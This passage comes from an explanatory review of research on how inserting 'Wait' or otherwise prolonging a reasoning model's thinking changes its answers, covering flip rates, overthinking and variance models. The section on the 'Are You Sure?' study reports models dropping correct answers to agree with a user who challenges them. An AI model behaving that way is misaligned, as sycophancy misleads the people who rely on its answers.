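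The word was also less productive in a model with little reasoning training, which had evidently copied the habit of writing "wait" without learning to use it well. Hwang and colleagues compared the model above, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, a successor to s1-32B trained on about 1,000. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often. But in the model trained on more examples, a "wait" was about four times as likely to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise of more than 80 points in the probability of the correct answer.

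### The state before the word

When a model writes "wait" on its own and then reconsiders, both may have a common cause inside the model. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for such a cause in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used a crosscoder, which breaks down the activations of two related models into a shared set of features, each active in only some contexts. From 32,768 features, they picked the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" just before it appeared and the 50 that most lowered it.

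They then steered the model by adding one feature at a time to its activations as it tried to find three prime numbers that add up to 100. One feature made the model return to its initial approach, another made it repeat that it didn't know, and a third made it recall unrelated facts. Adding a fourth feature led it to conclude, while subtracting that feature produced "Wait a second, hold on" and a search for other possibilities. Many of the features that raised the probability of "wait" just made the model repeat the word.

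These examples come from a single question, so they can't show how common each behaviour is. They do show that a model's internal state before "wait" can influence the kind of reasoning that follows. An inserted "Wait" isn't preceded by the state that leads a model to write the word itself, so its effects may be different.

### Inserting "Wait" after a correct step

Kou and colleagues tested the effect of inserted words on 300 partial solutions in which the last step was correct and the model's next sentence had not revised it. After that step they inserted "Wait,", "Hold on,", "Hmm,", "Okay,", "Next," or nothing, and generated four continuations of each. "Next," was the neutral reference. Since the model had shown no sign of doubt and had no error to find, any extra revision after "Wait," compared with "Next," would come from the word.

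A language model labelled whether the first three sentences of each continuation revised the step, without being shown which word Kou and colleagues had inserted. The table shows the percentage of continuations it labelled as revisions, for two versions of OLMo-3 with 7 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Inserted text | RL from the base model: before | After | RL after training on traces: before | After |
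|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| "Okay," | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% | 10.2% | 11.8% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% | 12.2% | 15.1% |

According to the judge, "Next," and "Okay," had about the same effect as inserting nothing, while all three expressions of doubt increased revision. In the first model, "Hold on," increased it as much as "Wait," did, so similar expressions seem to share the effect. The gap between "Wait," and "Next," in that model grew from 6.7 to 15.3 points during reinforcement learning. The gap was 36.2 points in the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which doesn't write "wait" itself but could have learned the word's meaning from ordinary text.

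Kou and colleagues had also chosen in advance an outcome that didn't require a judge. An automatic detector checked whether the continuation restated the quantity from the last step with a different value. After reinforcement learning from the base model, values changed slightly less often after "Wait," than after "Next," with a difference of −1.2 points (95% interval −4.5 to 2.0). A summary elsewhere in the study gives −2.3 points for the same test, with an interval that also includes zero. In the Qwen2.5-32B base model, the detector found changed values in 3.8% of cases after each word.

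These figures can't establish whether "Wait," makes a model change its numbers or only talk about revising, because the detector failed the check that Kou and colleagues had planned for it. When another language model reviewed 50 continuations that the detector had flagged, it confirmed a changed value in only 5. The reviewing model also found a changed value in 19 of the judge's revisions, and the detector had missed all of them. Kou and colleagues therefore call the null result on changed values uninformative and the whole insertion test inconclusive.

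Kou and colleagues compared the judge with a panel of ten people with doctoral-level training on 40 continuations. The judge detected only 26.8% of the revisions that the panel found, but it rarely reported a revision where the panel found none (specificity 93.9%). If it misses revisions equally often after every word, the true effect of "Wait," is larger than the table shows. But continuations after "Wait," may use more of the phrases that the judge associates with revision, which would exaggerate the gap. A second judge, from a different model family, agreed better with the panel. It also found more revision after "Wait,", but by only 6.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the first judge, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

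The experiment inserted the words only after correct steps in the middle of a solution, where the best response is to check and continue. Even with a perfect detector, it could not have shown whether "Wait," helps a model correct a wrong step or changes the final answer when the model is about to stop.

### More checking, different answers, or both

The evidence that doubt words produce more talk of checking is fairly consistent. Kou and colleagues found this with both of their judges, and "Hold on," and "Hmm," had similar effects to "Wait,". The words that followed Ringel and colleagues' learned token also fit this pattern. Budget forcing also inserts "Wait" when the model usually already has an answer, and Hwang and colleagues report that natural "waits" at that point mostly introduce a double-check.

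A model can check more without changing its answer. Of the revisions that the first judge identified after "Wait,", it classed no more than 1.3% as replacing a correct value with a wrong one. That judge is unreliable, but Troitskii and colleagues used another method and also found that responses could get longer with little change in accuracy. They steered the Llama model for its first 100 tokens on 100 MATH500 problems, of which it had originally solved 81. The feature that had made it express uncertainty lengthened its responses by a median of 28%, and it solved 84 problems. The feature that had sent it back to its initial approach lengthened them by 39%, and it again solved 81. Neither score differs from the original by more than chance could explain. But the feature that had led the model to conclude or try again lengthened responses by 45% and reduced the score to 61.

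Wording can nevertheless change final answers. The strongest evidence is the gap of about 5 points between "Wait" and "Alternatively" in Ringel and colleagues' Llama model, which is far too large to be sampling noise. But the gap may not come from the doubt that "Wait" expresses, because "Alternatively" has its own meaning and the continuations could differ in length. Kou and colleagues used a more neutral reference word but did not measure final answers. Estimating how the meaning of "Wait" affects accuracy requires a neutral string, continuations of equal length and final answers from the point where the model tried to stop, and none of these experiments combines all three. "Wait" itself likely causes more checking, and the choice of string can clearly change answers, but it is unknown how many answers change because "Wait" expresses doubt.

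## How answers change when thinking is prolonged

Making a model think past its natural stopping point can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong. Most experiments don't include a neutral string for comparison, so they measure only the total effect of extending the thinking.

### Helpful and harmful flips

Helpful flips correct wrong answers, and harmful flips spoil right ones. When a model answers the same questions before and after an extension:

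number right after − number right before = helpful flips − harmful flips

Prolonged thinking affects a model's score only when it flips an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model that goes from 70 right to 72 may have made 2 helpful flips and no harmful ones, or 12 helpful and 10 harmful. A good rule for when to extend thinking would help far more in the second case, because it could prevent harmful flips.

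The number of flips also depends on how many answers are right to begin with. A simple two-state model treats every answer as either right or wrong. Suppose each extension spoils a right answer with probability h and repairs a wrong one with probability g. If a share p of the answers is right before the extension, the share afterward is:

p′ = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g

If each extension corrects a fraction g of the wrong answers and makes a fraction h of the correct answers wrong, then at accuracy p the losses, ph, equal the gains, (1 − p)g, when p = g/(g + h). An extension lowers accuracy that is above this level and raises accuracy that is below it. Each extension multiplies the distance from this level by 1 − g − h, so accuracy moves steadily toward it as long as g + h is less than 1.

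An extension can lower a strong model's accuracy even when it is twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If each extension spoils 5% of right answers (h = 0.05) and repairs 10% of wrong ones (g = 0.10), accuracy moves toward 66.7%. A model that starts at 90% loses 4.5 points and gains 1 in the first extension, which leaves it at 86.5%. A model that starts at 40% loses 2 points and gains 6, which takes it to 44%. After ten extensions, they would be at about 71% and 61%.

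The two-state model assumes that g and h are the same for every question and every extension, and that earlier attempts don't matter. But a language model is less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one on an easy question than on a hard one, and it can read its earlier attempts. The two-state model also ignores the possibility that extension may spread a model's guesses more widely without improving its reasoning. The formula for a single extension is more robust than the long-run prediction. It is exact if h is the average over the answers that are right at that moment and g is the average over those that are wrong.

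### "Are you sure?"

The same effect appeared before reasoning models, when a user questioned a model's answer. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten language models on seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies and answering science questions. A simulated user then challenged each answer, whether or not it was right. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

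Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones, but 88.4% of its initial answers were right. Changing 10.4% of those right answers lowered its accuracy by about 9.2 points, while correcting every wrong answer it changed would have raised it by only 3.5. Laban and colleagues measured a net loss of 6.4 points.

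The wording of the challenge mattered. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" and by 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Neither phrase adds information about the question, so the gap comes mainly from what the words imply. But the second phrase states an opinion, and Laban and colleagues attribute the flips to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. An inserted "Wait" doesn't express a user's opinion, so its effect may be smaller.

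### Adding "Wait" again and again

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) shows how repeated "Waits" can make a model switch back and forth between answers. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model first chose 9.11. After one "Wait", it lined up the decimal places and correctly concluded that 9.11 is smaller. After a second "Wait", it again found that 0.11 is less than 0.8, but then claimed that 9.11 has the larger whole-number part and returned to its wrong answer.

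Wu, who attributes most of s1's scaling curve to enforced maximum lengths, examined how up to seven "Waits" changed s1's answers to the 30 AIME problems from 2024. Most answers never changed. Of two problems whose answers changed early on, s1 solved only the first after one "Wait" and only the second after two, so its score stayed the same. After the fourth "Wait", the score rose and fell because the answer to a single problem kept changing.

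For four other models, Wu appended "Wait" to the finished response and sent the whole conversation back to the model. The table gives averages over three runs, or two for DeepSeek-V3. R1-Distill-32B is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model | Accuracy at first, after one "Wait" and after two | Same answer after first "Wait" | Same answer after second "Wait" | Second continuation identical to first |
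|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3%, 30.0%, 30.0% | 85.0% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3%, 14.4%, 15.6% | 85.6% | 87.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6%, 16.7%, 18.9% | 70.0% | 82.0% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 77.8%, 77.8%, 77.8% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 55.6% |

R1-Distill-32B changed one of its 90 answers (30 problems in three runs) after the first "Wait" and two after the second. Qwen2.5-72B changed 27 answers after the first "Wait", but the number right rose only from 14 to 15. Most of those changes were probably from one wrong answer to another, because few of its answers were right to begin with.

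The last column shows how often the extra tokens contained no new reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 often wrote that it would re-check its work and then repeated the same solution word for word. Wu tried to prevent this by raising the temperature to about 2. Repetition decreased, but Qwen2.5-72B's initial accuracy fell from 15.6% to 1.7%. R1-Distill-32B remained fairly accurate and still kept 96.7% of its answers.

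### Forty rounds of revision

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer series of extensions in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, with 40 rounds on 90 AIME problems. They tested QwQ (a reasoning model from the Qwen team), three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and LIMO (a model trained on a small set of reasoning examples). In each round, they removed the model's stated final answer and appended either "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model assigned the higher probability.

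Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ and the smallest R1-trained model (1.5 billion parameters). It rose at first and then fluctuated for LIMO and the R1-trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate of helpful flips stayed below 10% in every model and stopped growing after about ten rounds. Harmful flips were more common than helpful ones in the two models whose accuracy fell.

The models often kept their wrong answers. The 32-billion-parameter model kept 72% of them, the 14-billion-parameter model 70%, the 1.5-billion-parameter model 58%, LIMO 54% and QwQ 32%. If the flip rates are also shares of the initially wrong answers, QwQ changed more than half of its wrong answers to different wrong answers and rarely reached the right answer when it revised.

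An early rise in accuracy that levels off resembles the two-state model's approach to g/(g + h). The same pattern would appear if the answers to only a few questions could flip and most of those had flipped by the tenth round, so average accuracy isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Zeng and colleagues also sampled five solutions to each question and revised the shortest and the longest separately. For the two larger R1-trained models, the short solutions improved considerably and the long ones much less. Both groups covered the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. Starting accuracy probably doesn't explain it either, because correct solutions tended to be shorter than wrong ones, so the short group would have had less room to improve. Extending a solution therefore seems to help most when the model has stopped earlier than it usually does on that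 question.

### A right answer reopened

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, tested budget forcing on three R1-trained models. When a model finished before using its 32,000 tokens, they cut the response at the first sign that it was concluding, appended "Wait" and let it continue, up to 20 times. The table shows accuracy without and with budget forcing. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

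| Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3% → 24.6% | 23.6% → 19.9% | 33.9% → 33.4% | 19.2% → 17.7% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% → 50.1% | 40.5% → 35.1% | 50.7% → 47.8% | 37.9% → 36.6% |
| 14 billion | 68.9% → 70.2% | 52.8% → 52.6% | 55.6% → 56.8% | 51.5% → 51.9% |

Each figure averages 128 answers per question, so random variation between answers can't account for losses of 4 or 5 points on AIME. The two smaller models lost accuracy on all four tests, while the largest gained slightly on three. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, too, the smallest model lost accuracy and the 14-billion-parameter one did not. The two-state model can explain this pattern only if g and h differ between language models. If g and h were the same for all of them, the weakest should have gained the most, because it had the fewest right answers to lose.

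On AIME 2024, more forced rounds lengthened the smallest model's thinking from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, and its accuracy fell throughout. Aghajohari and colleagues show how this happened on one geometry problem, whose answer is 113. The model reached 113 in 9,287 tokens, then re-checked and confirmed this answer after each of the first two "Waits". After the third, it looked for a better method, found that two of its calculations disagreed, and settled on 15. The researchers suggest that "Wait" leads models that already check their work to second-guess it and overwrite useful progress.

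The same model could benefit from more thinking when it wasn't told to reconsider. Aghajohari and colleagues' method, Delethink, pauses the model at intervals, deletes most of its earlier reasoning and lets it continue from the question and the most recent part. It raised the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.3% to 37.2%, whereas budget forcing had lowered it to 24.6%. The comparison doesn't show that the meaning of "Wait" caused the difference, because Delethink also changes what the model can read. Delethink also mainly gives unfinished reasoning more room, while budget forcing reopens reasoning that the model had finished. But given Delethink's gain, the losses under budget forcing don't prove that this model had run out of useful thinking.

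### Thinking past a right answer

A model can also lose a right answer without being forced to keep thinking. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of overthinking, in which a model continues after reaching a right answer. The overthinking is wasteful, or "verbose" in their terms, if the model keeps that answer, and harmful if it ends with a wrong one.

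They measured both with answer forcing. The software split each complete trace into steps at line breaks, then cut it before the first step and after each one. At each cut, it appended "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a formatted answer, and a second language model extracted the result. The earliest cut that gave the right answer marked the point where the model had thought enough.

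The harmful overthinking rate is the share of all questions for which cutting the trace at some point gave the right answer but the full trace ended with a wrong one. The table shows the results for two text-only models.

| Model and test | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy at natural length | Accuracy if stopped at first right answer | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
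| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Both models were far more accurate with natural-length thinking than without thinking. The higher figures for ideal stopping are an upper limit that can't be reached in practice, because stopping at the right answer requires already knowing it. Overthinking was also extensive. Qwen3's AIME traces averaged 372.5 steps, but stopping at the first right answer would have cut this to 29.9.

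The harmful rates are probably too high, because a single right answer at any cut is enough to count. On a question with four options, five independent guesses would include the right one 76% of the time, and these traces had well over 100 cuts. Successive forced answers are far from independent, but some of the right ones must have been lucky guesses that the model never adopted. The cue may also raise the rates, because it states that the model has solved the problem when it may still be comparing options.

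Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the main explanation for harmful overthinking. In their tests with images, it affected 24% of solved free-answer questions and 11% of solved multiple-choice ones, even though a correct guess is less likely without options. The AIME results support their argument, since a blind guess there has a one in a thousand chance of being right, but those rates come from only 30 problems. The free-answer questions may also have produced longer traces, which would give the model more chances to pass through the right answer.

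In a sample of 4,842 harmful traces from the image tests, another language model attributed most of the errors to faulty logic or to misreading the picture, and few to arithmetic. One model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, although it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

Ending the trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for several steps reduced wasteful overthinking but not harmful overthinking. With a threshold of five steps, the average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 8.9, while the reported harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. The size of this rise is doubtful. By definition, accuracy plus the harmful rate equals the share of questions on which the model was right at some point. Shortening the same traces can't increase that share, yet it rises from 76.6% to 82.7% in the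 reported figures.

### Reflection that mostly confirms

Answers appear to change less when researchers count only those that a model writes down. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 traces for each model. They used a language model to find every candidate answer in each trace, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these extractions correct. Kang and colleagues define reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next.

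More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems and took longer to reach a first answer on hard ones.

These findings are compatible with the high rates of harmful overthinking because Kang and colleagues count only answers the model wrote, while Caldarella and colleagues also count answers that appear only when the software forces one. Together, the studies suggest that models seldom abandon a right answer once they have written it down, but often fail to write down one they could have given earlier. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern late in the trace. On AIME 2025, the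 models' probability for their current answer kept rising toward 1 after accuracy had levelled off, so late thinking mostly reinforced the existing answer.

Reflection may be more valuable in training than in use. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces cut after the first through sixth candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on the longest traces gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better correction afterward for only 0.3.

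None of this reflection was forced. A forced extension begins after the model would have stopped on its own, when it has already had the chance to make its easiest corrections, so the extra thinking probably corrects fewer wrong answers than one would expect from these figures.

### Reconsidering when the model is uncertain

Extending a model's thinking might work better if researchers did it only when the model is unsure. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) first examined how often models change course by themselves. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and collected more than a million traces. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player frees a car from a crowded grid. GPT-4o judged whether each trace switched strategies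 partway through.

Only about 6.31% of traces contained such a shift, and those traces were generally less accurate than the rest. As with natural "waits", this doesn't show that the shifts cause the errors. But if the shifts reflected a real ability to notice and correct mistakes, they should have become reliably helpful when the model was uncertain, and they didn't. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), however, found that models which show these moments are much less likely to get stuck in repetition on complex problems.

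d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then prompted reconsideration from outside. After the model had answered, they queried it again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predictions for the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. They averaged entropy over each first response and separated the 20% of responses with the highest average from the rest. Prompting the model to reconsider these high-entropy responses improved accuracy on all three tasks, by 8.41 points on MATH500 and by less on the other two.

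The two-state model helps explain why this could work. Uncertain answers are more often wrong, so reconsidering them can fix more errors and spoil fewer correct answers. The models were also weak from the start. The smallest solved only 35% of MATH500 problems after its training, so it was probably well below the level at which reconsidering starts to hurt.

The result is weaker evidence that expressing doubt helps, because the second query also gave the model another attempt and its cue told the model to work step by step. A high-entropy response may be partly bad luck, so a second attempt could do better even without a cue. Separating these effects would require a second query with a neutral cue.

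### Translation

Translation is a useful test outside mathematics because it has no single right answer, so quality can decline gradually. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, inserted the word "wait" once when a model tried to stop thinking. They used eight open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and texts ranging from literature to biomedical abstracts. They ran each model with two limits on thinking length and scored its translations on four automatic measures, which gives 64 comparisons.

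The extra word lengthened the thinking, often by 100 to 200 tokens or more, and 55 of the 64 scores fell, though only slightly. On the two measures where a Gemini model graded translations from 0 to 100, no average fell by more than about 0.6 points, and several rose slightly. The other two measures, from models trained to predict translation quality, fell by up to about 0.03 on scores mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's decision to stop is meaningful and that forcing it to continue adds noise. They didn't read the traces to check this, and no human judges rated the translations.

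More thinking did help when the models had a specific revision task. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a source text and their own first draft of its translation, and asked them to improve the draft. For models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, editing without thinking produced translations similar to or worse than the draft, while editing with up to 500 or 1,000 thinking tokens produced clearly better ones. The smallest model showed no clear improvement, and the largest already improved its drafts without thinking. The editing prompt specified what to examine and included a complete draft to compare with the source, whereas an inserted "wait" does neither.

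## Better reasoning or wider guessing?

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) argues that when forced thinking first raises accuracy and then lowers it, the early gain only looks like better reasoning. On this account, each added "Wait" spreads the model's answers more widely. Some spread lets the model hit right answers it would otherwise have missed, but too much makes right answers less likely.

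### The measured rise and fall

Ghosal and colleagues tested three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They lengthened thinking in two main ways. In one, they replaced each attempt to stop with "Wait" and varied only the number of replacements. In the other, they added "Wait" as often as needed to reach an exact length between 256 and 16,384 tokens, then ended the thinking.

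The table shows the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K with the first method.

| Average thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 385 (natural length) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 70.3% |

The test has about 1,320 questions, so neither change is likely to be due to chance. Ghosal and colleagues report that accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024. Other experiments don't always show the rise. In Aghajohari and colleagues' tests, a model of the same size and origin lost accuracy on AIME 2024 without gaining any first.

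The exact-length method produced a steadier decline, but it can cut a trace in the middle of a line. In one example, the model correctly simplifies √242 to 11√2 with a budget of 256 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, it repeatedly writes that its factorisation may be wrong. The budget runs out just after "242 = 2 *", and the model answers 2. Truncation probably caused at least part of that error.

Another example sets a minimum length for the model's reasoning. In the problem, a family adopts 7 kittens, and then its two cats give birth to 21 and 12 more. When the model has to think for at least 256 tokens, it correctly answers 40. When the minimum is 2,048, it writes that it has spent enough time on the question and answers 33, which leaves out the adopted kittens. It had considered and rejected 33 early in its reasoning, so it was returning to that answer rather than guessing wildly.

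### Two bell curves

Ghosal and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a simple model in which every answer is a point on a line. The language model's answers follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance v. The reward for an answer follows a second bell curve, with variance w, which peaks at the best answer. The centres of the two curves lie a distance d apart. The average reward is:

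R = 1/√(2π(v + w)) × exp(−d² / (2(v + w)))

Longer thinking is supposed to increase v and leave w and d unchanged. A larger v brings the exponential closer to 1, because more answers land near the best one even though the centre is in the wrong place. It also shrinks the factor in front, because the same answers cover more of the line. To find where these effects balance, write s = v + w and take the logarithm:

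ln R = −½ ln(2πs) − d²/(2s)

The derivative with respect to s is (d² − s)/(2s²). It is positive when s is below d² and negative when s is above it, so the average reward peaks when the two variances add up to d². For d = 2 and w = 1, the peak is at v = 3:

| Answer variance v | Sum of variances | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.121 |
| 15 | 16 | 0.088 |

There is no such peak if d² is smaller than w. The sum of the variances is then above d² even at v = 0, its lowest possible value, so any extra spread lowers the reward. With d = 0.5 and w = 1, for example, the reward falls from 0.352 at v = 0 to 0.193 at v = 3. Spreading the answers should therefore help only on questions where the model is far from the correct answer, and hurt where it is already close.

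The calculation shows that a rise and fall can occur without better reasoning, but not that this is what happened. Better reasoning would mean a smaller d, which the model excludes by keeping d fixed. Reducing d from 2 to 1 with no spread raises the reward from 0.054 to 0.242, twice the best that spreading can achieve. The curve would also rise and then fall if thinking first reduced d and later increased v.

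### Answers that are simply right or wrong

The bell-shaped reward gives partial credit for near misses, but GSM8K doesn't. If the right answer is 40 kittens, 39 earns no more than 33. To apply to GSM8K, the explanation therefore can't depend on how close an answer is to the correct one.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 90% and the right one 8%. If extra thinking flattens these to 55% and 30%, the model will be right more often. But if it flattens them until hundreds of answers are about equally likely, the model will be right less than 1% of the time. When the right answer is already the most likely, flattening can only lower its probability.

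This version requires the right answer to be a strong runner-up on many questions. The smallest model initially got 17.8% of the GSM8K questions wrong, and its net gain was 5.1 points, so extension must have corrected at least 29% of its wrong answers, and more if it also spoiled some right ones. Guessing blindly among possible numbers would correct almost none. Either the right answer was already likely on many of the questions the model missed, or the extra thinking helped to find it, which would be better reasoning in the ordinary sense.

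### What the entropy measures

To test whether answers spread out, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy. On GSM8K, the entropy of the smallest model's answers rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136. On MATH500, it rose from 0.02 at 2,657 tokens to 0.12 at 4,983 and 3.0 at 16,109. The main analysis uses only this model, but an appendix reports the same trend for the other two. All three were distilled from the same teacher model, so the result may not hold for other model families.

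The increase is large, but it can't come only from different final answers. At 16,109 tokens on MATH500, the model was still right 78.3% of the time. For different final answers alone to produce an entropy of 3.0, there would have to be about 90,000 equally likely wrong answers per question if the entropy is in natural-log units, or more than 1,000 if it is in bits. The measure is based on the probability of the model's whole answer, so it probably also includes variation in wording, which doesn't affect accuracy.

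Ghosal and colleagues also drew each set of answers from a single finished trace. The entropy therefore measures how undecided the model is at the end of that trace, not how much separate traces disagree. If a trace ends halfway through a new check, the model may be undecided even if it had settled on an answer earlier.

The evidence is weakest for the rising part of the curve. On MATH500, accuracy rose by 1.5 points, or seven to eight problems out of 500, as entropy first increased from 0.02 to 0.12. That gain could be due to chance, and the entropy was still very low.

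Unforced thinking has the opposite effect on uncertainty. In *EAT*, Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) inserted the end-of-thinking token after each line of a natural trace and measured the entropy of the next token. It started high, fell, and settled at about the point where accuracy levelled off. Their values aren't comparable with those of Ghosal and colleagues, because they used different models and looked at only one token of the answer. But the fall in entropy suggests that length alone doesn't spread a model's answers. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. It found that accuracy rose along the natural traces of models with up to 120 billion parameters, although some right answers were lost on the way.

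### Other causes of the same curve

If natural thinking narrows a model's answers and forced thinking widens them, the forcing itself may be the cause. One possible cause is the doubt that "Wait" expresses, which could raise entropy by leading the model to take probability away from an answer it had settled on. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that words such as "wait", "check" and "hold" were common among the 5% of tokens where a model was least certain what to write next. This is uncertainty about the next word rather than the answer, but it fits the idea that models associate these words with doubt.

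In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used "Wait" to extend a model's thinking on AIME problems, then looked for doubt in the text of 80 cases where it changed a right answer to a wrong one. The model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In 54 cases, it explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake, and in 10 its text became repetitive. In one case, it correctly counted 220 possibilities, then wrote that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198.

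These proportions favour doubt, but other figures in the study contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues list 24 helpful and 79 harmful flips between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, which would be a net loss of 55 answers on 60 problems, yet they report that accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. They also argue that forcing didn't cause the drop, because naturally long traces were about as inaccurate as forced ones. That comparison is weak, since models tend to write their longest traces on the hardest problems.

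Loops could explain the fall in accuracy even if the model doesn't become less certain of its answers. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tested models from the family that Ghosal and colleagues used. At low temperature, the 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its AIME responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature should therefore reduce the fall in accuracy if loops cause it, and worsen it if the answers are already too widely spread.

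Another possibility is that forced traces are unlike anything in the model's training. According to *Reasoning Cache* (2026), models can't reliably keep improving at lengths far beyond those used in their reinforcement learning. Length alone doesn't explain the GSM8K peak at about 1,100 tokens, because the same model's natural traces averaged 2,657 tokens on MATH500. But its training may have included no examples of thousands of tokens of reconsideration after a simple sum.

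None of these three explains the early rise. Repeated attempts may explain it better. *e3* (Setlur, Yang et al., 2025) describes an idealised model that makes up to k independent attempts and stops when it recognises a right answer. If each attempt fails with probability p, the model fails overall with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.7, it succeeds 30% of the time with one attempt and 76% with four. This gain depends on the model's ability to check its answers. If the checks are unreliable, further attempts also replace right answers with wrong ones, as in the two-state model.

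Setlur and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the model was better at checking an equation than at finding one. After reinforcement learning, it kept improving when it thought for 8 to 16 times its training length. On multiplication, which it was poor at checking, it gained at most 2 points from thinking for 16 times its training length. When they first trained the model to verify its multiplication, longer thinking helped there too.

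A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained to search and check on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, continued to improve up to 32,000 tokens. It also did better than budget forcing with two to eight "Waits". Small models can therefore benefit from longer thinking if they have learned how to use it.

The explanations make different predictions. The last column of the table concerns a majority vote, which takes the most common answer from many continuations of the same trace, all after the same number of forced extensions.

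| Explanation | Neutral string, same length | Larger model | Majority vote after extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer thinking widens guesses | Same rise and fall | Less to gain, as more answers start out right | Little change while the favourite answer stays the same |
| "Wait" expresses doubt | Smaller fall | Smaller fall if it judges its work better | Falls if continuations agree on a wrong answer |
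| Loops | Similar fall | Smaller fall | Little help if continuations repeat the same text |
| Unfamiliar text | Similar or larger fall | Depends on its training | Helps if the errors differ |
| Repeated attempts with checking | Similar rise | Larger rise if it checks better | Rises with single-answer accuracy |

Ghosal and colleagues did not use a neutral string, so their curves can't separate wider guessing from doubt. They also tested no model above 8 billion parameters, which they list as a limitation. Evidence on size comes from other experiments and counts somewhat against wider guessing as the only cause. If longer thinking only spread out the answers, the weakest model should have had the most to gain, but in tests by Zeng and colleagues only the larger R1-trained models gained at first. Size alone doesn't determine the result, though, because QwQ, with 32 billion parameters, also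 declined.

The vote would be the most direct test of the claim that the early gain is an illusion. If making the model think longer raises the accuracy of single answers but not of the vote, the model is only guessing more widely. If both rise, its most common answer has improved on some questions.

### Several traces and a vote

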